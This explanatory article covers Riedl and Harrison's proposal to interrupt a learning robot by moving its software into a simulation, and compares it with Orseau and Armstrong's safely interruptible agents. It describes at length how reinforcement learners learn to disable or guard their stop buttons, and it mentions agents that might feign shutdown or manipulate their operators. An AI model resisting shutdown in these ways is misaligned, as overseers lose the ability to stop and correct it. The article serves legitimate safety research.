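# Riedl and Harrison's "Enter the Matrix": interrupting a learning agent by moving it into a simulation

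## Why would a learning agent disable its own stop button?

*Enter the Matrix* is a short paper by the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison about robots that learn while they work and the switch that stops them. Riedl and Harrison think robots working near people will probably always need such a switch, because sensors and motors fail, designers specify goals badly, and a robot that keeps learning can pick up a harmful habit. In an interruption, the switch takes control away from the robot's own program so that a human can steer the robot remotely to somewhere safe, and afterwards the robot returns to its task.

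A robot that learns from reward could learn to disable its stop button. To prevent this, Riedl and Harrison propose connecting the robot's software to a simulation while it is interrupted, so that the reward never stops. Riedl put the idea on a project page in 2016. He and Harrison posted the paper as a preprint in March 2017 and revised it in November 2018. The revised version went to an AI safety workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, and the dblp bibliography's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019) lists it in the opening session.

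### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The learning program, called the agent, works in a series of time steps. At each step it is in some state, which covers everything it can register about its situation, including its own position, the human's position, and whether somebody is holding the button down. It picks an action, which leads to a new state and a number, the reward. The designer chooses the rule that produces the reward and tries to make a high total correspond to a job well done. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and learning means improving that policy.

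Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The agent multiplies a reward one step ahead by a discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. A point twenty steps ahead is worth 0.82 of a point today if γ is 0.99, but only about a millionth of a point if γ is 0.5. With γ at 0.5, rewards beyond the next few moves would have almost no effect on the agent's choices.

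Riedl and Harrison's agent uses an algorithm called Q-learning. It keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a state *s* and an action *a*. The entry, the Q-value, is the agent's current estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that state. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received and *s′* is the state it has just reached. The term with "max" is the highest Q-value among the actions *a′* available in *s′*, which is the value if the agent takes the best known action next. Adding *r* to the discounted maximum gives a new estimate of the action's value, and subtracting the old entry gives the error in that entry. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once.

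Over repeated trials, a reward also raises the table's values for the steps that lead to it. Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The agent steps into a cell that gives a reward of 10 points, and its entry for that step rises from 0 to 5, half of the reward. On a later trial, it takes a step with a 1-point penalty into the cell next to the reward. The best entry available there is now 5, so the new estimate for the penalised step is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and its entry rises from 0 to 1.75. The agent now assigns a positive value to a move that has only ever brought an immediate penalty. After enough trials, it can follow these values to the reward from anywhere in the grid.

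This only works if the agent sometimes tries actions that look inferior, because the table has no useful information about actions the agent has never taken. Learning agents therefore occasionally take a random action. This is called exploration.

### How the button becomes an obstacle

The robot now gets a stop button, which a human occasionally presses to steer it away from the place where it earns its reward. The interruptions affect what the robot learns only by lowering the Q-values for staying at work, which settle lower than they otherwise would because staying sometimes leads to a period without reward.

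Then, during exploration, a random action disables the button. This step earns no more than any other step away from the task, but it puts the robot in a new state where the button no longer works and the reward is never interrupted. With γ at 0.99, an endless stream of 10 points per step has a discounted value of 10 / (1 − 0.99), or 1,000. If interruptions pull the average down to 5.7 points per step, the value is about 570. As the table comes to reflect this difference, the "max" term carries the higher value back into the entry for disabling the button, then into the entry for the step before it, and eventually into the entries for walking towards the button, so the robot learns to leave its task and disable the button deliberately.

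A learning agent can disable its stop button without wanting to survive or understanding what being switched off means. It learns to do this through the same calculation of expected reward that guides the rest of its behavior. Riedl and Harrison call this the big red button problem. The phrase draws on Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which describes an agent learning to disable a red button to keep its expected reward.

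A robot could also learn to stand between the human and the button instead of disabling it. Arnold and Scheutz's *The "big red button" is too late* describes a milder case, in which a robot has a job to do outdoors but learns to avoid going outside at all after a person has had to fetch it in from the rain. People still control the robot, but it has stopped doing its job because of what it learned from an intervention meant to protect it.

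Riedl and Harrison present this as a future possibility. A robot would need sensors that could detect the button and limbs that could interfere with it, and it would have to keep learning after it was deployed.

### The grid world

To show that the problem can arise in practice, Riedl and Harrison built a grid world, a simulated floor of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Researchers use grid worlds because they contain so little that when an agent does something odd, there are few possible explanations.

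The agent earns 10 points for every time step it spends in the blue task cell and loses 1 point for every step elsewhere. A red cell holds the button. A simulated human moves once every five time steps and presses the button on reaching the red cell. Remote control then moves the agent off the blue cell in a random direction. Once the human has moved on, the agent returns to its task. When the agent is in the red cell, it can also disable the button permanently. Training runs for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

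The human in this world presses the button about fifty times in a trial, whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot reduce the interruptions by acting more carefully, only by disabling the button. This makes the demonstration clean but rather stark, since a real operator would mostly press the button for a reason, and a real robot could sometimes learn to remove that reason.

Riedl and Harrison ran the agent under three conditions before they tried their own method.

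| When the human presses the button | Points in a trial | Steps outside the task cell | What the agent does about the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (Case 1) | 9,967 | 3 | Leaves it alone |
| Only after training has ended (Case 2) | 5,655 | 395 | Leaves it alone |
| During training (Case 3) | 9,945 | 5 | Disables it |

The step counts follow from the scores. Each step outside the task cell lowers the score by 11 points, the 10 the agent fails to earn and the 1 it loses, so a trial with *n* such steps ends on 10,000 − 11*n*. In Case 1 the agent walks straight to the blue cell and stays there, which earns 9,967, the highest possible score from that starting position. Disabling the button would only waste time. The agent has never been interrupted, so nothing in its table favors going to the button.

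The agent in Case 2 gets the same training before the human starts pressing the button. It then loses more than 4,300 points and does nothing to stop the loss. Riedl and Harrison attribute the low score to gaps in the agent's table. The agent has never been in a state where somebody is holding the button down, so all its Q-values for such states are still zero and it picks its moves at random. Once the human lets go, the agent is back in states it knows and reaches the blue cell.

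In Case 3 the button is pressed while the agent is still learning. The agent learns by trial and error that it does better with the button disabled, so it ends up going to the red cell at the start of the trial to disable the button before it starts work. Its final score is 22 points below the maximum. The two extra steps it spends outside the task cell account for the whole shortfall, so interruptions no longer lower its score.

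The agent lost 4,312 points to the 50 presses in Case 2, or about 86 points per press. Avoiding a single press therefore saves nearly four times the 22 points the agent loses by taking the detour. The agent also looks far enough ahead for this saving to justify the detour. With γ at 0.99, a loss of 86 points twenty steps away weighs about as much as a loss of 70 points now. With γ at 0.9, it weighs about as much as a loss of 10, too little to justify giving up 22. A sufficiently short-sighted agent would leave the button alone, but short sight is not much of a safety measure because it would also make the agent useless for any job whose reward comes late.

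Case 2 and Case 3 differ only in whether the agent is learning when the human presses the button. The grid, the reward and the button are the same. The reward rule contains no term for the button, and a designer who read it through would find nothing wrong with it.

### Why the simple remedies fall short

Case 2 suggests finishing the training and switching learning off before the robot goes near a person. An agent whose table never changes can't learn to disable its stop button, but it also can't learn the layout of its owner's house or adjust when somebody moves the furniture. Riedl and Harrison are concerned with robots that have to keep learning in use. The Case 2 agent's behavior was not very reassuring either, since it moved at random whenever the button was down.

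A milder version suspends learning only while the human holds the button, so the agent records none of the reward it misses during the interruption. But when the button is released, the agent is some distance from its task and has to walk back, losing 11 points a step with learning switched on again. If its next update joins the last state before the interruption to the first state after it, the table will show a sudden jump from the best cell in the grid to a worse one, which disabling the button would have prevented. Whether this remedy works therefore depends on how the algorithm treats the gap, which is the question Orseau and Armstrong took up.

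Another approach doesn't change how the agent learns, but keeps it from interfering with the button. Arnold and Scheutz report that Riedl's 2016 project page, *Big Red Button*, covers two variants. In one, the robot cannot see the button. In the other, it is physically unable to intervene when a human decides to press it.

Both variants protect the button only as long as the robot's abilities stay limited. A robot that cannot see the button may still see a person walking towards the wall where it hangs, and if that sight regularly comes before a loss of reward, it is enough for the robot to learn to get in the way. A strong casing around the button works until the robot has the strength or the tools to open it. Neither variant removes the incentive, so a more capable robot could still act on it. Arnold and Scheutz read Riedl's proposal as an attempt to find a method that would work even for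 a robot perceptive and dexterous enough to get round any physical obstacle.

The last simple remedy is to give the agent extra reward during an interruption to make up for what it loses, but the right amount is hard to set. In the grid world, 10 points for each step under remote control would cover the interruption but not the walk back, so the agent would still gain by disabling the button if it expected to walk more than a couple of steps over the whole trial. If the reward were raised to cover the expected walk, any interruption with a shorter walk would earn the agent more reward than the task, giving it a reason to get itself interrupted. This would do little harm if the human pressed the button on a fixed round, but if the human pressed it when the robot did something dangerous, the agent would get extra reward for dangerous behavior.

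To avoid both errors, a designer would have to know in advance how much reward the agent would lose from each interruption, which depends on the task, how long the human holds the button and where the robot ends up. Riedl and Harrison's method doesn't require this estimate. The agent keeps collecting its ordinary reward in a simulated copy of its surroundings while the human moves the real robot, so there is no loss to compensate for.

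## How does the switch to a simulation work, and what did the experiments show?

A robot's learning program is connected to the world only through sensors and motors. Cameras and other sensors fill a data structure with numbers, which the program reads, and the motors turn the numbers it sends back into movement. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) put the switch to a simulation on these two connections.

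Riedl and Harrison took the idea from adversarial attacks, in which an attacker feeds a machine learning system inputs designed to be misread. For example, a picture that looks ordinary to a person can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. In their version, the robot's operators supply the false input, and the robot acts as if it were still at work.

### What happens when the human presses the button

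Suppose a robot is stacking boxes and a child walks into its path. The operator presses the button. The robot's software now gets its data from a simulated copy of the room instead of the real sensors, and its motor commands go to a virtual body in that copy. The physical robot halts, and the operator can steer it away by remote control. Meanwhile, the virtual robot keeps stacking virtual boxes, and the agent receives its usual reward.

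Riedl explained in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Creative AI with Mark Riedl & Scientists Support a Nuclear Ban* (2017), that the agent may even continue the action that would have endangered somebody, since the real robot has stopped moving. The paper's title refers to the film *The Matrix*, in which people live in a simulation without knowing it, though in the paper it is the machine that is placed in a simulation.

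The agent may well notice that somebody has pressed the button. Riedl and Harrison allow for this, because their method hides only the effect of the press. The agent can learn that people walk to the wall and press a red button, but its reward is the same afterwards, so it gains nothing by stopping them.

Arnold and Scheutz describe the result as more an "exile" than a shutdown. They also point out that the condition is strict, because even a slight effect of the diversion on the system's expected reward might be enough to push the system towards resisting it.

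### What the simulation has to match

Riedl and Harrison require the simulation to produce data in the same format as the robot's sensors. Its physics must also be close enough to reality that an action has the same outcome in both.

To meet the first requirement, the simulation must produce photorealistic images for a robot with cameras, or a point cloud for a robot with depth sensors. A point cloud is a set of positions in space that marks where surfaces are, and the software can produce one by sampling points from the virtual objects. Somebody also has to scan the robot's surroundings beforehand. Riedl and Harrison were optimistic that this could be done. Other researchers had trained agents in video games and found that some of what the agents learned carried over to the real world, and Riedl and Harrison expected that an agent would soon be unable to tell a rendering from reality.

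Current systems come fairly close to meeting the first demand, at least for robot arms working at a table. In *GSWorld*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) build a copy of a real scene from pictures taken with a phone and the robot's own cameras. They use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small colored blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. A printed marker on the table fixes the scale. The simulated camera images and motor commands have the same format as the real ones, so the same control program can run in both settings.

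The physics is harder to get right, and even small errors change the reward. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent earns less whenever the button is down, so it has a reason to avoid or disable the button. If the task is easier, the agent earns more and has a reason to get itself interrupted.

In the grid world, a 1% error in the simulated reward would be enough to give the agent an incentive to disable the button. With about fifty presses of five steps each, the agent spends about 250 steps of each trial in the simulation. If it earned 9.9 points a step there instead of the 10 it earns in the real task, it would lose 25 points a trial. It would lose only 22 by disabling the button, so doing that would raise its total score. The incentive would be weak, and an agent with a low discount factor would ignore it.

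Roboticists do not expect to eliminate such errors. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the differences between simulated and real environments, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) write that exactly replicating a robot's real dynamics is not practically achievable. Simulators simplify friction and contact between objects. They usually leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load, weakening the motors. They also tend to represent people as simple figures with preset movements, which is a problem for a device that people will mostly use when somebody is near the robot.

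The survey adds that a robot trained in simulation can still succeed in reality if its policy tolerates the differences between the two. That is less reassuring for Riedl and Harrison's purpose, because a policy might work adequately in both and still earn somewhat more reward in one, which is enough to give the agent a preference about whether the button is pressed.

Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, measured gaps of this kind. They work for Kaedim, whose reconstruction software they tested. They built two simulated copies of a two-armed robot's workplace, a careful one with Kaedim's software and a cruder one with a standard open-source method. They ran two robot-control models on five tasks in each copy, twenty times per task, and compared the scores with those from the real robot. The average gap was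 7 percentage points of the maximum score for the careful copy and 17.5 for the cruder one.

Scores in the simulated copies were sometimes higher than in the real task and sometimes lower. One model averaged 3.5 points out of 30 when it stacked real blocks, 7.75 in the careful copy and 12.75 in the cruder one. The other model averaged 3.65 points out of 10 when it moved a real cup onto a board, but 0.25 in the cruder copy. If these scores were rewards, the switch would teach a learning agent to favor interruptions while stacking blocks and to resist them while moving the cup.

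The careful copy did much better on the cup, at 3.75 points. In nine of its ten combinations of task and model, the difference from the real robot was small enough to be due to chance. But twenty attempts can reveal only fairly large differences, so an agent that learns over thousands of trials could detect a gap that this test would miss.

### Returning to the physical robot

The simplest way to end the interruption would be to reconnect the agent to the robot as soon as the operator releases the button. The agent's sensor readings would then jump from the simulated task cell to wherever the operator left the robot.

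The jump itself does not disturb Q-learning. The table records how good each action is in each state but not which state normally comes next, so the agent only has to recognize which state it is in. Some agents also learn a model of how states follow one another. Riedl and Harrison expect such an agent to conclude that any state has a small chance of leading to any other, and to treat the jumps as noise as long as they are rare.

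The trouble is the walk back, which an agent that is still learning records as lost reward.

To illustrate with made-up values, let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1, with the same rewards as in the grid world. Staying in the task cell forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. The cell next to it is also worth 100, because the agent collects the reward on its next move. A cell two moves away is worth −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, and one three moves away is worth −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1.

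Now suppose the operator leaves the robot three moves from the task cell and the agent regains control there. The last thing it did was to stay in the simulated task cell, an action with a Q-value of 100. It registers a reward of −1 and a new state worth 79.1, so it corrects the entry:

New estimate: −1 + 0.9 × 79.1 = 70.19

New entry: 100 + 0.1 × (70.19 − 100) ≈ 97.0

The simulation protected the agent's reward while the button was down, but one abrupt return afterwards took 3 points off the value of staying at work. More interruptions would lower it further. If the button were disabled, the value would stay at 100, so the agent again has something to gain from disabling it.

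If the agent regains control when the robot is already in the task cell, the result is different:

New estimate: 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100

The estimate equals the old entry, so the entry doesn't change. Riedl and Harrison therefore use a two-phase procedure that delays the agent's return until the robot is back at work.

In the first phase, the software duplicates the agent. One copy takes control of the physical robot and heads back to the task, using the policy the agent had at that moment. This copy does not explore or update its Q-values, so the trip back does not affect them. The other copy stays in the simulation, where it keeps working, earning reward and learning.

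The second phase begins when the physical robot reaches a state that gives the highest immediate reward the agent has ever received. The software then shuts down the copy in the simulation, transfers its Q-values to the agent in the robot and switches learning back on. The agent experiences the simulated task followed immediately by the real one, without the walk in between.

Riedl and Harrison give two reasons for waiting until the agent gets the highest reward, rather than any positive reward, before reconnecting it. First, many tasks are cycles, such as fetching a box, carrying it and putting it down, with most of the reward at one point in the cycle. A robot that has reached that point is properly back in its routine. Second, as the arithmetic above shows, if the agent returned to a state with a lower reward, the lower value would pass back into the table. If several states give the highest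 reward, any of them will do.

The reverse mismatch can also occur, with the physical robot reaching the best state while the simulated copy is between rewards. In the illustration, if the simulated copy were three moves from its task cell and then found itself in the real one, it would raise the entry for its last move from 79.1 to about 81.2. Interruption would then seem to bring a slight gain. Riedl and Harrison argue that this would not teach the agent to press the button itself, as long as moving is penalized and the button is far enough away for the penalty to outweigh the gain. This safeguard is weaker than the one against losses because it depends on how the designer sets the rewards and where the button is.

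The transfer of Q-values also makes the simulation's accuracy more important, because whatever the agent learns during an interruption goes back into the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies trained in simulation can score well by exploiting errors in the simulator, and that such policies can be dangerous on a physical robot. The agent has little time to learn such exploits during a short interruption, but it could accumulate some if people interrupt it often.

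### The method in the grid world

Riedl and Harrison tested the full method in the same grid world, with the human pressing the button throughout training (Case 4). The agent left the button alone and finished with 9,967 points, the same score as the agent that nobody interrupted.

During each press, the software tracked two positions. The physical robot moved away from the blue task cell under remote control, while the agent's state still placed it in that cell and it kept receiving 10 points a step. The agent registered that the button was down and learned to stay where it was. It would only have lost points by disabling the button, as in Case 1.

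The agent's reward of 9,967 points overstates the work the robot did. In each trial, the physical robot spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back, a little over five for each button press. It took another three steps to first reach the task cell, which left about 734 of the 1,000 steps for work. A score based on the physical robot's work would have been about 7,100. The agent in Case 3, which disabled its button, worked for 995 steps. With the simulation, people still lose about a quarter of the robot's work to interruptions, but the agent doesn't act to prevent this because its score no longer reflects the loss. An owner who wanted to measure the robot's productivity would need a separate record.

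This test also met both requirements for the simulation automatically, because a grid world can be copied perfectly. It shows that the procedure for handling rewards works when the copy is exact, but it doesn't show how much error the method can tolerate.

To test whether phased restoration was necessary, Riedl and Harrison removed it (Case 5). The agent still went into the simulation when the human pressed the button, but it regained control of the robot as soon as the human let go. It scored 9,758 points, 209 fewer than with the full method. The difference equals 19 steps of walking back, at 11 points a step, spread over 50 presses. The agent never learned to disable the button in 10,000 trials.

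Disabling it would have earned the agent more points in total, since the agent in Case 3 finished 187 points higher. Riedl and Harrison take this as a sign that the agent could in principle have learned to disable it, and therefore as an argument for phased restoration.

On its own, Case 5 is weak evidence for that. Each press reduced this agent's reward by only about 4 points, compared with 86 in Case 2, because the simulation covered the interruption and the walks back were short. With later rewards discounted at γ = 0.99, avoiding all the future losses is worth roughly 20 points at the start of a trial, slightly less than the 22 points the agent loses by taking the detour. The agent may have failed to discover the advantage, or the advantage may have been too small after discounting.

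The November 2018 revision of the paper adds a more convincing test. Riedl and Harrison moved the button and set the reward for every cell except the task cell to 0 instead of −1. With these changes, the agent without phased restoration disabled the button every time, while the agent with the full method did not.

Riedl and Harrison changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Under the new reward, each step away from the task loses the agent 10 points instead of 11, which is only a small difference. The position of the button could have a larger effect, since it determines how long the detour is and how often a random move takes the agent there. In the new layout, the agent received its full reward while the human held the button down, but the points it lost by walking back were still enough to make it disable the button.

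## How does the proposal relate to Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agents?

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford had already published a different answer to the big red button problem in 2016. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the agent stays connected to its real sensors during an interruption, and the operator overrides its choice of action. Whether the agent then learns to resist interruption depends largely on how its algorithm treats the override.

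### An interruption as a borrowed policy

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that learns to avoid going outside because people bring it in when it rains. It earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. It rains half the time, and the robot earns nothing for a trip that a person has to interrupt. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting one.

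Orseau and Armstrong say the problem arises because the robot treats the interruptions as part of its task. They want an agent that learns nothing from interruptions, or at least acts as if it will never be interrupted again.

They therefore define an interruption as a policy that the operator imposes on the agent for a time. The trigger, I, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on what has happened so far. It might be 1 when a human has sent a stop signal or when the robot is at the edge of a cliff. The interruption policy, πINT, picks the actions in the meantime, such as stepping back from the edge. A third quantity, θ (theta), also between 0 and 1, limits how often the agent obeys the trigger. If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action *a* after the history *h* is:

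INT(π)(a | h) = θ · I(h) · πINT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

I is 1 when the operator presses the button and 0 otherwise. When I is 1 and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its own policy the other 10%. When I is 0, it follows its own policy.

Orseau and Armstrong let the stop button fail some of the time, say one time in ten, because if the operator overrides the agent every time in some situation, the agent can never find out what its own choice would have led to. They raise θ, the probability that the button works, towards 1 as the agent learns, so the button becomes reliable in the long run.

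### Acting as if nobody will press again

Their definition of safe interruptibility takes the policy an agent has learned by some point in training, while people were interrupting it, and compares it with the best possible policy, assuming nobody interrupts the agent from then on. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap between the two policies' rewards shrinks to zero as training goes on. This has to hold for every trigger and every interruption policy, with some schedule on which θ rises to 1. In a weaker version, only the average gap has to shrink to zero.

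An agent that maximizes the reward it actually gets can fail this test, as Orseau and Armstrong show with a two-state example where γ = 0.5. In the first state, action *a* earns 1 point and leads to the second state, where *a* earns another point. Action *b* in the first state earns 0.9 points and leaves the agent where it is. Interruptions occur only in the second state and force the agent to take *b*, which earns nothing there.

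Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take *a*, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, the first step still earns 1 point. The second earns a point at most half the time and counts for half, so it adds at most 0.25. All later steps add at most 0.5, and some of them will also be lost, so always taking *a* is worth less than 1.75. Always taking *b* is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, because the agent never enters the state where people can interrupt it.

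The reward-maximizing agent therefore chooses *b* and avoids interruptions, while a safely interruptible agent keeps choosing *a* despite the lower reward. If the interruptions stopped, *b* would still earn 0.2 less than the optimum, and more training would not eliminate that difference.

### Which algorithms qualify

Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification, because its update uses the value of the best action in the next state, whichever action the agent takes there. In the example, the entry for *a* in the first state moves towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 even when an interruption comes next. Learning the value of the best policy while following another is called off-policy learning.

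An algorithm called Sarsa is on-policy, which means that it learns the value of the policy the agent is actually following. Where Q-learning has the "max" term, Sarsa has the Q-value of the action *a′* that the agent takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If the operator has imposed *a′*, Sarsa uses its low value to update the entry for the previous step, and in the two-state example it learns to prefer *b*. Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change, replacing the imposed action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this variant is safely interruptible.

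The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards and a suitably declining learning rate. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state forever, though more and more rarely. Interruptions interfere with this, so the exploration rate and θ have to change together. For example, on the *n*th visit to a state, the agent can explore with probability 1/√n while θ is 1 − 1/√n. At the hundredth visit, it explores 10% of the time and the button works 90% of the time. At the ten-thousandth, it explores 1% of the time and the button works 99% of the time. The chance that the agent explores and nobody overrides it is at least 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never runs out of chances to try an action.

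Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version of the property for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer program could generate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must resist its off switch. They leave open whether the property extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly.

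### Why did the Q-learning agent disable its button?

Riedl and Harrison's agent used Q-learning, and in Case 3 it learned to disable the button. This is consistent with Orseau and Armstrong's proof, which covers only interruptions that change which action the agent takes. As El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) explain in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the reward and next state must not depend on the interruption once the state and action are given. This holds only if the agent records the action it actually performed.

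The earlier illustration, with γ at 0.9, α at 0.1 and both the task cell and the cell next to it worth 100, shows what difference this makes. The agent chooses to stay in the task cell, but a one-step interruption moves the robot one cell to the left. The reward for that step is −1, so the new estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89.

If the agent records that it moved left, the entry for moving left approaches 89, the value of a voluntary step left. The entry for staying remains at 100, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the button. If it records that it stayed, the entry for staying drops from 100 to 98.9, because staying now appears to sometimes move the robot out of the cell. The interruption is then treated as part of the environment, and Q-learning correctly finds the best policy for that environment, which is to disable the button.

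Riedl and Harrison do not say which action their program recorded during remote control. They call the press itself "a stochastic state change", and the result of Case 3 is what one would expect if the program treated the robot's displacement the same way.

Their grid world also differs from the proof in that the button works every time, so θ is 1 from the start. The agent can never stay in the task cell while the button is down, so it can't learn that staying there would earn 10 points, and its estimate for that situation comes only from the forced moves. This low estimate passes back into the entry for staying while the button is up. The agent could therefore learn to disable a button that never fails, even if the program recorded every action correctly. Case 3 is a fair warning about Q-learning as a programmer might casually set it up, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

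An experiment at DeepMind supports the first of these explanations. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small warehouse where the agent has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points. Half the time, one cell of the corridor stops the agent and holds it until the trial ends, and the agent loses 1 point per step. The agent can switch this mechanism off by taking a longer path and stepping on a button.

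Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents that were recent at the time. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to use the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, left it alone, as the theory predicts. But to get this result, they had to alter Rainbow's program so that when the interruption replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up, it learned from the move up.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) turned this into a general theory in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They prove that Q-learning ignores any modification of its actions, not only interruptions, provided it still visits every combination of state and action infinitely often. They also ran four algorithms on simplified versions of two of the DeepMind tests: the off switch, and one in which a flask of whisky stands on the agent's way to a gold coin. Drinking the whisky earns a few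 points but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updating on the action its own policy would pick next | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updating on the action actually performed next | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward | Yes | No |

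The difference depends on whether the update takes the modification into account. Leike and colleagues had attributed it to off-policy versus on-policy learning, but the version of Sarsa in the second row of the table is on-policy and still leaves the switch alone.

No algorithm in the table passes both tests. The ones that ignore a human's override also ignore the effects of the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes get an agent to pass both by deciding, for each kind of intervention, whether it records the action it chose or the action it performed. If Q-learning recorded its chosen moves after drinking, it would learn to avoid the flask, but recording its chosen moves in the off-switch test would teach it to disable the switch.

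### Riedl and Harrison's account of the earlier method

Riedl and Harrison describe Orseau and Armstrong's technique as a change to Q-learning that prevents rewards received after an interruption from updating earlier Q-values. They add that it works only if a new parameter in the Q-learning equation relaxes slowly enough, which requires finding the right schedule by experiment. They say their own approach avoids this limitation.

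Most of this is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong modify Sarsa and leave the Q-learning equation unchanged. The parameter θ doesn't appear in either update; it sets how often the agent obeys the button. They also give two schedules that are enough for any environment meeting their assumptions, so nobody needs an experiment to find one that eventually works.

A practical objection is that "eventually" may be a long time. On the second schedule, θ is 1 minus a constant divided by the logarithm of the time step. If the constant is 1, the button would still fail about one time in fourteen after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such slow rates cover the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster rates may be enough in practice. An engineer might well have to find out by experiment how much faster the rate can be for a particular robot.

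### Changing the behavior or the observations

Orseau and Armstrong write that they change the agent's behavior "instead of modifying the observations received by the agent". Riedl and Harrison modify the observations instead. Leike and colleagues briefly list this idea among the other proposed solutions to the interruption problem.

Orseau and Armstrong's earlier method has the stronger guarantee. It comes with proofs, though these describe what happens after unlimited training, and the ones for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite, fully observed world. Riedl and Harrison acknowledge that they have no formal proof that a Q-learning agent could never learn to disable the button under their method. The earlier method also requires much less, because it needs no copy of the world, only correct bookkeeping and a button that is allowed to fail at first. And because the agent sees its body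 move during the override, it experiences no jump when it regains control, so it doesn't need anything like phased restoration.

The simulation has advantages too. The button can work from the first press, which matters for the safety of anyone near the robot. The method may also suit more algorithms. Sarsa, for example, would have no imposed action to learn from, because the simulation would carry out the action it chose. This is a conjecture, since Riedl and Harrison tested only Q-learning. The operator can also carry the robot anywhere while its software is in the simulation. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, an interruption has to consist of actions the robot could have taken itself. A person who picks the robot up changes the environment, so the proof no longer applies unless the designer counts something like "shut down and wait" as an action that results in the robot being moved.

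Under either method, the agent doesn't plan for interruptions. The warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain, and people will keep having to fetch it. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people stop every night at 2 am. Ideally, it would put down whatever it is carrying beforehand, but they think this may require a completely different solution.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, see a danger in an agent that plans as if its stop signal will never come. Such an agent has no reason to protect itself from the stop button, but it might still learn that its operators expect the button to work and will scrap a machine that ignores it. It could then "play dead" when somebody presses the button. Since playing dead loses it reward, it might also try to persuade the operators or gain power over them. Only an agent that can reason about people's expectations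 could behave this way, and an agent that uses a Q-table for a small grid world cannot.

Giving up the blindness is also difficult. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its makers correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a broad class if the agent simply maximizes its expected total reward. Orseau and Armstrong's result is compatible with this because safe interruptibility is a narrower property and their agent does not maximize the reward it will actually get.

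Recent guidance relies less on the agent's incentives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that regulators should require external controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, citing, among other results, Orseau and Armstrong's finding that only some algorithms are safely interruptible. Such controls don't change any incentive the agent has to avoid interruption.

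### Several agents, and agents with memory

The 2016 proofs cover a single agent, and those for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that it always knows which state it is in. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that safe interruptibility can fail when several agents learn together. For example, a self-driving car may learn to follow so closely that the driver in front no longer dares to brake. They address this by signalling every interruption to all the agents, which then discard those steps from their learning.

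Memory causes another kind of problem. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) combines Orseau and Armstrong's definition of an interruption with Langlois and Everitt's model and applies them to a simulated drone. The drone has to fly through moving traffic to reach its destination. Its traffic data are late and incomplete, so its control program relies on a memory of past observations. A supervisor, such as a remote pilot, occasionally takes over the steering.

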